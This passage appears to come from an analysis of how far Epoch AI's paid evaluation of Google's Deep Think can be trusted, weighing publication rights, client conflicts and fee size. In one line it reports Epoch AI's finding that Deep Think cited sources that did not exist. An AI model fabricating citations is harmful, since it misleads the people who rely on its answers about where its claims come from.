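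Editorial control doesn't necessarily include the right to publish. Epoch AI could have had full control over the wording of any published report while Google kept the right to decide whether to publish one. If so, the report might have appeared only because its main result was good. A sentence stating who could stop publication would settle this.

The fee is little reason to doubt Epoch AI's finding that Deep Think cited sources that did not exist, because Google had nothing to gain from that finding. The record score deserves more caution, since it was good for Google and Google later hired Epoch AI again. But OpenAI and xAI are also clients, and would have reason to complain if Epoch AI exaggerated a rival's score. Epoch AI's reputation also depends on people trusting its benchmark, especially after the dispute over o3.

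The size of the fee would help a reader decide how much caution is reasonable. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025. A $50,000 fee from Google would have been less than 1% of that grant, and Epoch AI could easily have done without it, but a $2 million fee would have been nearly a quarter of the grant and much harder to give up.
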